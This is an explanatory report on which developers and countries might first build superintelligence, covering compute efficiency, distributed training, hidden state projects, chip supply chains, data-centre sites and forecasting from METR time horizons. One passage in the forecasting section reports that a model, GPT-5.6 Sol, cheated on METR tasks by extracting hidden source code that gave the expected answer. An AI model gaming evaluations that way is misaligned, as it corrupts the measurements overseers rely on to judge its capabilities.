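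Hernandez and Brown (2020), whom Pilz and colleagues cite, found that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition program fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the compute needed fell 2.5-fold a year, halving every nine months. For language models, researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That range is equivalent to a fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year, so the sixfold rate in the table is slightly above it.

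Estimates differ partly because some tasks have more room for improvement than others. Some estimates also include savings from cheaper chips. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier, a 3.2-fold drop per year, but hardware may account for part of the saving. Estimates also depend on whether researchers count better training data as a better algorithm. Finally, some algorithms save much more compute in large models than in the small ones that are cheap to test.

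A comparison of two models released in July 2025 suggests that a developer can get close to the frontier with a small fraction of the largest compute budget. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 100 times as many as a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, yet Grok 4 scored less than two points higher on the ECI. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, though, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. A developer that learns from other models' outputs also needs less compute of its own. Taking the lead is harder, and none of the 2025 and 2026 models that Epoch AI lists below 10²⁵ operations led the index when it came out.

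### A small group with a new idea

The human brain is a good reason to take small groups seriously. A common estimate is that it does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what one H100 chip can do. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so their brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many, and Grok 4 perhaps 500 times as many. If the estimate is about right, some way of learning needs far less compute than companies now use. But this count leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain, and nobody knows how to reproduce the result in software.

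Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models won't reach human-level intelligence. He left Meta and started AMI Labs to build "world models". These would learn from video and other sensor data how the world changes and what an action is likely to do. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience rather than from human text.

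Some Chinese institutions are trying other routes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a project in Wuhan whose developers hope AGI will emerge from systems that learn from real human activity rather than the web. CSET has also studied Chinese research on brain-inspired AI and on connecting brains to computers, both of which appear in the government's 2017 AI plan. That plan aims for a "first mover advantage", which is some evidence that Beijing was thinking about who would be first well before its recent programmes to spread AI through the economy.

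At its early 2026 rate, Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on compute. To get ahead, a laboratory that could spend $500 million a year would need a method more than 36 times as efficient as Anthropic's. If efficiency improves threefold a year, as it ordinarily does, a gain that large takes more than three years. A single discovery could plausibly provide it, but the small gains researchers find every month could not.

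The laboratory would also have to keep its method from the leaders until it had finished. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model. If a company with less compute could work out the method that quickly, the leaders could probably work out an outsider's method too, or buy the company that found it. They would then have the new method and 36 times as much compute as the outsider.

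The leaders' secrecy is another obstacle. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how a model's abilities depend on compute, data and design. Outsiders could build on that work, but they now have to rediscover much of what the leaders have learned since. Starting from an open-weight model can save them some of that effort.

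Newcomers such as Anthropic and xAI have reached the frontier within a few years, but they did it by raising billions of dollars and using much the same methods as everyone else. None of the small projects with unusual methods in Fitzgerald and colleagues' 2020 survey is at the frontier today.

An outsider's chances depend mostly on timing. If a SAR arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, an outsider has about a year to find a method, prove it works at scale and build something with it. If language models stall instead, the leaders' compute will give them less of an advantage and outsiders will have more time. A small group seems to have a few percent chance of being first if superintelligence arrives before 2030. That chance should be several times higher if LeCun is right about language models.

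### Volunteers and open-weight models

Most of the people who make the best open-weight models are employees of companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, rather than volunteers. These companies have large budgets, though smaller than those of the leading American companies.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged by four months on average. That amounts to eight ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated three months and seven points. The lag used to be much longer, since an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

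The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. The best models' scores on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag meant a much lower score.

A short time lag can also hide the remaining gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

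A model that is a few months behind the best is good enough for many customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and office tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. If customers switch, the leaders will have less money for compute and their lead could shrink. That would help the companies just behind them more than it would help volunteers.

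Volunteers would have to train a model themselves, on computers scattered around the world. The chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. A method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo has each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with the other sites' changes. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the changes in pieces instead of all at once. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 398* that in tests on models with billions of parameters, it cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold while keeping quality similar.

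The company Prime Intellect used an open version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on machines in several countries. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. INTELLECT-1 learned from about a trillion tokens, so its training took

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² operations.

Participants trained Covenant-72B over the internet, and its makers described it in early 2026 as the largest run of its kind. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 5 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 1/140 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and 1/1,000 of its estimate for Grok 4. Both estimates are speculative. Both models date from the summer of 2025, so the gap to the frontier of late 2026 is probably larger.

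The compute in these distributed runs grew about eightfold in the roughly 16 months between the two models. This is nearly fivefold a year, about as fast as the largest training runs have grown. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that volunteers are catching up.

Better methods for sharing results won't close the gap, because somebody still has to supply the chips. Matching the estimated compute used to train Grok 4 would take about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed. People who own that many chips can rent them to an AI company, so they have little reason to give them away. Large companies can also use DiLoCo to link their own data centres, and Google, whose researchers invented it, has far more chips to link than any group of volunteers. A volunteer project is therefore very unlikely to be first unless it has a new idea that saves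 an enormous amount of compute.

### A hidden state project

A state could buy chips that volunteers can't afford. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign in 2020 of a large government or military project to build AGI, and the few projects with military connections mostly did basic research. But they used only public information, so they would have missed a well-hidden project.

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons why it would be difficult to build superintelligence in secret. The project would need a large workforce, and any employee might talk. Its data centres would use a lot of electricity and show up in satellite images. Foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out. A company would also have to keep raising money from investors, though a state wouldn't.

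The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans knew nothing about it until the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet spies knew about it years earlier. A secret superintelligence project might similarly stay hidden from the public while its main rival was fairly well informed about it.

The most detailed estimates of how large a hidden project could be assume the 2029 deal between America and China in *AI 2040*. In a supplement, Larsen and colleagues estimate how much compute China could hide without America getting unambiguous evidence of cheating, assuming that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that both its effort and America's monitoring were competent. Their 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that America detects the project later.

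In the scenario, a hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, while the world has about 200 million, half of them for AI research. The hidden project would have been one of the largest in the world a few years earlier. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* estimated that a leading company had about 500,000 in 2025 and would have 15 to 20 million by the end of 2027. In 100 days, a hidden project with 500,000 could train a model using more than three times Grok 4's estimated compute.

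Larsen and colleagues still expect the secret project to go slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarise the plan, estimate that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. Larsen and colleagues think somebody would very likely detect a project as large as the one in the scenario. They expect that by 2040 better monitoring technology will make them very confident that no such project exists.

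The decade depends on how quickly algorithms improve, because a hidden project could read published research even if it couldn't get more chips. In the scenario, the world's legitimate AI research has about 200 times as much compute as the hidden project. By the earlier formula, the hidden project would need 4.8 years to match what legitimate research could do at the start if algorithms improved threefold a year, and three years if they improved sixfold. Plan A therefore restricts algorithmic progress and lets legitimate projects advance mainly by adding compute, which a hidden project can't copy.

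It would also fail if somebody discovered how to learn as efficiently as a brain. Half a million H100s could perform about as many operations per second as half a million brains, which would be plenty for anyone who knew how to do this. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Hardware will get cheaper too. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a university's computers can train a dangerous AI, no country will be able to verify that its rivals aren't training one. Because of the access effect, university computers will probably be able to do this eventually, so an agreement can only postpone the problem unless countries use the time to solve it.

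None of these estimates applies directly to a race without an agreement. A state would then have no inspectors to deceive, but its project would have to beat companies working at full speed. If a leading company has 15 to 20 million H100s' worth of compute by the end of 2027, a hidden project with 500,000 would have 30 to 40 times less. Stolen weights could let it start with an equally capable model, but it would still have much less compute for the next one. A hidden project is therefore unlikely to win an open race in the next few years. Its chances would be better during a long pause, and better still if governments had dismantled most of the world's AI chips, because its 500,000 would then be a much larger share of the total.

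## Where would it be built?

Every project, hidden or not, needs chips, buildings to put them in and electricity to run them. No country supplies all of these by itself. A typical American AI model runs on chips that an American company designed and a Taiwanese company made, using Dutch machines and Korean memory. Superintelligence would be built wherever the data centres and their power supply are, but the chip supply chain limits which countries can have large data centres.

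### From chip design to electricity

The replacement times in the table are rough estimates, based on how long comparable projects have taken.

| Stage | Who leads | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google and Amazon (United States) | Nvidia alone has over 60% of AI compute | 2–4 years |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All of the most advanced machines | 10 years or more |
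| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Almost every leading AI chip | 4–5 years for one factory, longer for the whole supply |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all of the type that AI chips need | 3–5 years |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (United States) | Over 70% of AI compute | 1–4 years |
| Electricity | China | About a third of world generation; the United States has about a seventh | A few years for gas, about 10 for nuclear |

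Design is one of the easier stages to enter. Google designed and installed its first AI chip in about 15 months, though that chip could run models but not train them. The Nvidia figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which attributes much of the rest to Google and Amazon.

Lithography is the hardest part of chipmaking. A lithography machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon wafer, and only ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips need. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use the machines for volume production until about 2019. China can't buy EUV machines. The market commentator Heffernan writes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that a Chinese company announced a much less advanced lithography machine in 2023, but nobody has put it to use.

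TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in 2020 and started volume production there in late 2024. That factory is still far from being a substitute for Taiwan, according to *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, partly because of problems with training, permits and suppliers. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26% of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, work, compared with 90% at TSMC. At those rates, SMIC would need about three and a half times as many wafers as TSMC to produce the same number of working chips of the same size.

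AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. The Chinese company CXMT has started making the HBM3E generation in small quantities, more than two years after SK Hynix began mass production.

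Heffernan thinks electricity will decide the contest, because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as America in 2025. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028. But he estimates that the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity, so chips still limit China more than electricity does.

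A list of the supply chain's stages that starts with chip design overstates America's strength. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) covers everything from raw materials to the devices people use, and argues that the usual focus on chips, models and cloud computing hides areas where China is strong. Haver Analytics describes China as dominant in the raw materials for AI chips. China could therefore also disrupt the supply chain.

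### Who hosts the compute now?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, using data from company announcements, existing lists and web searches. Each system is on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. In March 2025, the United States had about 75% of these systems' total performance and China had about 15%.

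The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data and think they are broadly right. The dataset could still understate China's share, since Chinese companies disclose little, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat similar Chinese figures as a lower bound.

The largest sites have grown faster than the trends in the dataset suggested. Pilz and colleagues extended those trends and projected that the leading system would have 1 gigawatt of power and the equivalent of a million H100s in June 2027. Colossus 2, which xAI built in Memphis and SpaceX now owns, had passed both figures by the end of November 2026. It was the largest site in September, with 946 megawatts. Amazon's site in New Carlisle had overtaken it by November 6, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers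 ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), but Colossus 2 was ahead again within weeks.

The table lists the five largest sites from Epoch AI's *Data Centers* and, for comparison, a Chinese site from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). "IT power" is the electricity available to the computing equipment, excluding electricity for cooling. An H100-equivalent is the quantity of any chip needed to perform as many 8-bit operations per second as one Nvidia H100.

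| Site | Place | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
| Horinger | Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |

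Power alone is a poor guide to computing capacity. Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Horinger has about 480 because its Huawei chips do less computation with the same electricity.

This ranking can't provide national shares either. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 78%. When the database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this small number to the limits of open sources. Trade and ownership records are more useful for comparing countries.

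| What is counted | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known large systems, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Where AI computing power has ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 | Over 70%, in five companies | Just over 5% |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. America's share is rising. The country received 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarises the same research. The ownership figures, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), exclude smuggled chips and attribute rented chips to the cloud companies that own them, wherever the chips are and whoever uses them.

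Renting chips abroad greatly increases the compute available to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that they could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips they accessed remotely in other countries. That was roughly 15% of the world's total at the time, about three times the share that Chinese companies officially owned. ChinaTalk got nearly the same number by counting chips as by estimating what China's models would need, but it is confident only of the order of magnitude.

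American developers also rent compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center that belongs to SpaceX.

These distinctions matter to governments that want to intervene. The country that hosts a data centre can inspect it or cut off its power. The owner's home government can order the company to stop serving a customer. A Chinese developer that rents American-owned chips in Malaysia could face intervention from the Malaysian, American and Chinese governments.

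### How much training could one site do?

Suppose that a company devotes a site with 1 gigawatt of IT power to a single training run. It uses Nvidia's B200 chips, which draw up to 1,200 watts each in the largest servers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the chip's power by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the server, the network and other equipment. The number of chips is then

10⁹ / (1,200 × 1.74) ≈ 479,000.

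Each B200 can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, 2.5 times as many as an H100, so the site has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Abilene has nearly the same number per gigawatt.

Assume also that the run lasts 90 days (7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) without interruption and that the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed. Meta achieved about 40% when it trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, according to IT-Online's *Chinese innovation thrives on AI chip export controls* (2025). The run performs

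479,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × (7.78 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

That is about 15 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 and over 350 times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

Two of these assumptions probably make the result too high. Meta used 16-bit numbers. Chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers but tend to spend more of their time waiting for data, so 30% may be more realistic. An announced gigawatt may also include cooling, which would leave about 71% of it for the computing equipment. With both changes, the result falls to about 4 × 10²⁷, still eight times the estimate for Grok 4.

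Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would require, but a company could use a single existing site to train a model several times larger than any from 2025.

### What could move it?

Electricity is the most likely reason for an American company to build elsewhere. A large site has to wait to join the grid while the utility studies the connection and builds lines and substations. In 2024, the utility Dominion told developers in northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, to expect waits of up to seven years. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power, and the Abilene site has gas turbines.

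State politics also affects where data centres are built. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state, so a pause on data-centre approvals there would affect more of the industry than a pause in another state. It would delay new sites and extensions but wouldn't shut down sites already running. Ohio and Virginia, with seven sites each, are obvious alternatives, though Virginia's queue makes it less attractive.

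Local opposition usually moves a project only a short distance, if at all. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data centre outside the city, but the developer kept the site and went ahead without the city's water. In Memphis, residents objected to the pollution from xAI's gas turbines, but the company built Colossus 2 anyway. Opposition would have to succeed in many states at once to push the largest sites abroad.

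The Gulf states offer money, land and energy. In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site on a campus in Abu Dhabi that is meant to reach 5 gigawatts. The American government decides how quickly the campus can get American chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Industry Week In Review* reports one approval of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia. By the arithmetic above, those chips would use about 73 megawatts, so filling the campus would take nearly 70 times as many. War is another risk. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, but could disrupt Gulf investment in it.

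A European scenario extends AI 2027's compute forecast to 2031. It projects that Europe's AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, with 37% of that in France. Projects announced in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 gigawatts. The European forecast assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced there, which may be optimistic. The scenario also notes that chip factories are already running near full capacity, so a new European site would mostly take chips that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

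A conflict over Taiwan would cut the supply of chips for everyone. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if a war stopped production for a year, the world would end that year with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. The chips already installed would keep working, and most of them are in the United States, so a war would probably delay superintelligence more than it would change where it is built.

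Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a shock in the chip supply as the United States. That gives Beijing a reason not to attack Taiwan, but Lawfare suggests that export controls are weakening this deterrent, since China has less to lose from a disruption if it already can't buy Taiwan's best chips. If China learned to do without Taiwan's chips before the United States did, it could gain from a war that halted production at TSMC.

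Companies including Google and SpaceX have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and there are no neighbours to object. Sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre. With panels that convert 25% of this into electricity, a gigawatt needs

10⁹ / (1,360 × 0.25) ≈ 2.9 million square metres,

or nearly three square kilometres. The heat also has to go somewhere, and in a vacuum it can leave only as radiation. A surface at 47°C emits at most about 600 watts per square metre from each side, so the station would need another 0.8 square kilometres of radiators. Nothing in physics rules this out, but nobody has launched anything close to that size. Orbit matters for forecasts of the 2030s and hardly at all for 2027.

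### Can distant sites share one training run?

The usual way to split a training run is to give each site a copy of the model and a different part of the data. After every step, the sites exchange the parameter changes they have computed, average them and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange their changes to the parameters after each step. At two bytes per change, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which takes 1.6 seconds over a connection that carries 10¹³ bits per second. If each step takes 20 seconds of computing and the chips sit idle during the exchange, they are idle about 7% of the time. With DiLoCo, the method that volunteers have used, the sites could exchange changes after every 100 steps, and the chips would be idle less than 0.1% of the time. But the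 two copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the finished model slightly worse. Distance is a small problem, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre in about five thousandths of a second.

Large companies already train models across several computing systems. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google trained Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, and they expect power shortages to make the practice more common. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they can work on the same job. In China, a state-backed network connects computing centres in 40 cities and is supposed to be 98% as efficient as a single data centre, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. That efficiency claim needs independent testing on a large model, and even perfect connections wouldn't give China more chips.

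Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which copies of the model can make anywhere. An attempt that runs to 100,000 tokens is less than a megabyte of text, so it is easy to send back. The remote copies need updated parameters from time to time and may work with slightly old ones in the meantime. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, on computers around the world.

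A company that had built a SAR could spread its work even more widely. It might run hundreds of thousands of copies, each on a small group of chips, and the copies could exchange ideas and results as text, as human researchers do. The company could rent whatever chips were available in several countries, though the copies' larger experiments would still need big clusters.

Security, though, favours fewer sites. Every site that runs the model needs a copy of its parameters, and each copy gives a thief another chance to steal them. A company worried about theft might keep its best model in a few well-guarded American data centres, even if renting more chips abroad would speed up its research. The first superintelligence may therefore come from a network of sites, probably mostly within one country.

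### 2027 and later

Large data centres take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), so nearly all the sites that could train a leading model in 2027 are already running or under construction. The five largest that Epoch AI expects to be completed by 2028 are in Wisconsin, Indiana, New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee, and each will have more than 1,500 megawatts of IT power. The Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, China, should have 351 megawatts by early 2028.

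If a Chinese company has a 5% to 20% chance of being first, an American one has a chance of roughly 80% to 95%. The chance that an American company would do most of its training in the United States seems to be about 95%, given where the sites are. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 75% to 90% that a superintelligence or SAR built in 2027 would be trained mainly in American data centres. Predicting the state is much harder, because Indiana and Tennessee swapped first place within a month and a company may use several sites at once.

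The same reasoning doesn't apply to 2031. The European forecasters expect AI data centres to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, so more than 90% of the 2031 capacity would be built after the start of 2026. They still expect the United States to have a bit less than 70% of that capacity and China about 15%. These shares are in gigawatts, so they overstate China's computing power for as long as its chips remain less efficient.

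In a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a defender of AI 2027's compute forecast gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, because it might master EUV lithography just as American companies run short of power. If superintelligence takes until the late 2030s, a country's ability to make chips and build power stations will be a better guide to where it is built than the country's current share of data centres.

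## When do forecasters expect it, and how do they arrive at their dates?

Forecasters' published dates for superintelligence, and for milestones just short of it, range from 2027 to the next century. Forecasters use four main methods: extending a measured trend, modeling the research that produces better AI, surveying experts, and pooling predictions that anyone can submit.

### Extending a measured trend

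Many forecasters start from METR's time horizon. METR has people and models attempt the same software tasks, then fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which its success rate on that curve is 50%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it was about 12 hours.

If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the time it takes to grow from *h* to *H* is

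time = *D* × log₂(*H* / *h*).

Going from 12 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes log₂(167 / 12), or 3.8, doublings, and going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. The dates depend on how long each doubling takes.

| Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | Mid-2028 |
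| Seven months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The doubling time averaged roughly seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at 89 days since 2024, while METR's previous version gave 109 days for the same period, so the estimate depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Several later estimates are close to four months.

The seven-month doubling time for AI time horizons already looks too long. A METR researcher calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that spring. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the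 four measures, which Epoch AI attributes to models trained to reason at length before answering.

It is less clear whether the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI can max out the benchmarks without reaching AGI, progress will slow down a lot in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards expecting a slowdown. He thought companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and couldn't keep that up once it used most of their training compute.

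The doubling time could also change steadily. If it starts at four months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in November 2027 and passes any finite length within 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the horizon reaches a working year in mid-2029.

The AI Futures Project prefers an accelerating curve, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo forecast an Automated Coder in 2029. Replacing the accelerating curve with an ordinary exponential one, while keeping all his other assumptions, moved the date to 2034.

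### How long a horizon is long enough?

To turn the trend into a date for a milestone, forecasters have to decide what horizon the milestone requires. A model with a 50% horizon of one month fails at half of month-long tasks, so a company might not replace its programmers with it. Kokotajlo wondered in December 2025 whether full automation of coding needed an 80% horizon of one month or of 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling.

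His own requirement was a time horizon of three years until the spring, when he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

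Forecasters also guess the required success rate. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, its successors would reach an 80% horizon of one working month around the start of 2028, about eight months later than they would reach a 50% horizon of that length.

METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable because it has had too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks long enough that the model often fails them. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate that length, and the model's result on one or two tasks can change the estimate a lot. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR has to find skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

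Cheating makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

METR's update of November 20 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker where success required judgement. For example, METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who wrote the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,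 also say in its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A trend in time horizons therefore shows steady progress on work that a computer can mark, but it shows very little about research taste, the skill that separates a SAR from an Automated Coder. The tasks used to measure it are also tidier than most real ones. Using data from inside the companies, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

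If horizons on real work doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay everything by about 20 months. Naam argues that the delay will be longer because, between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests faster growth at lower success rates. In March, the company's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. So the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, although they are still unreliable at short tasks.

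### Modelling the research

Some forecasters model the inputs to progress so they can account for possible changes that a trend line leaves out, such as a chip shortage or AI starting to do the research itself. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain, allowed for better algorithms, and then estimated when somebody would have that much compute. Her median was 2050 for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Tom Davidson then built a model in which partial automation speeds up research, and got 2040 for AGI.

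The AI Futures Model bases its forecast on measurements of current AI systems instead of the brain. It starts with estimates of how much compute and how many researchers the leading company will have each year. In the model, programming and experiments produce better algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Better algorithms and more training compute raise "effective compute", the amount of compute needed to get the same result with a fixed set of algorithms. As effective compute rises, the AI gets better at coding and choosing experiments. This speeds up the research, and the calculation repeats with the new speed.

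The forecasters also estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. They originally based this estimate on METR's time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers).

The uplift method is simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity to extend is uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's August estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The time remaining is

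5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The answer is sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Staff at Anthropic gave an average of 4 in an April survey, and starting there gives September 2027. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks those figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029.

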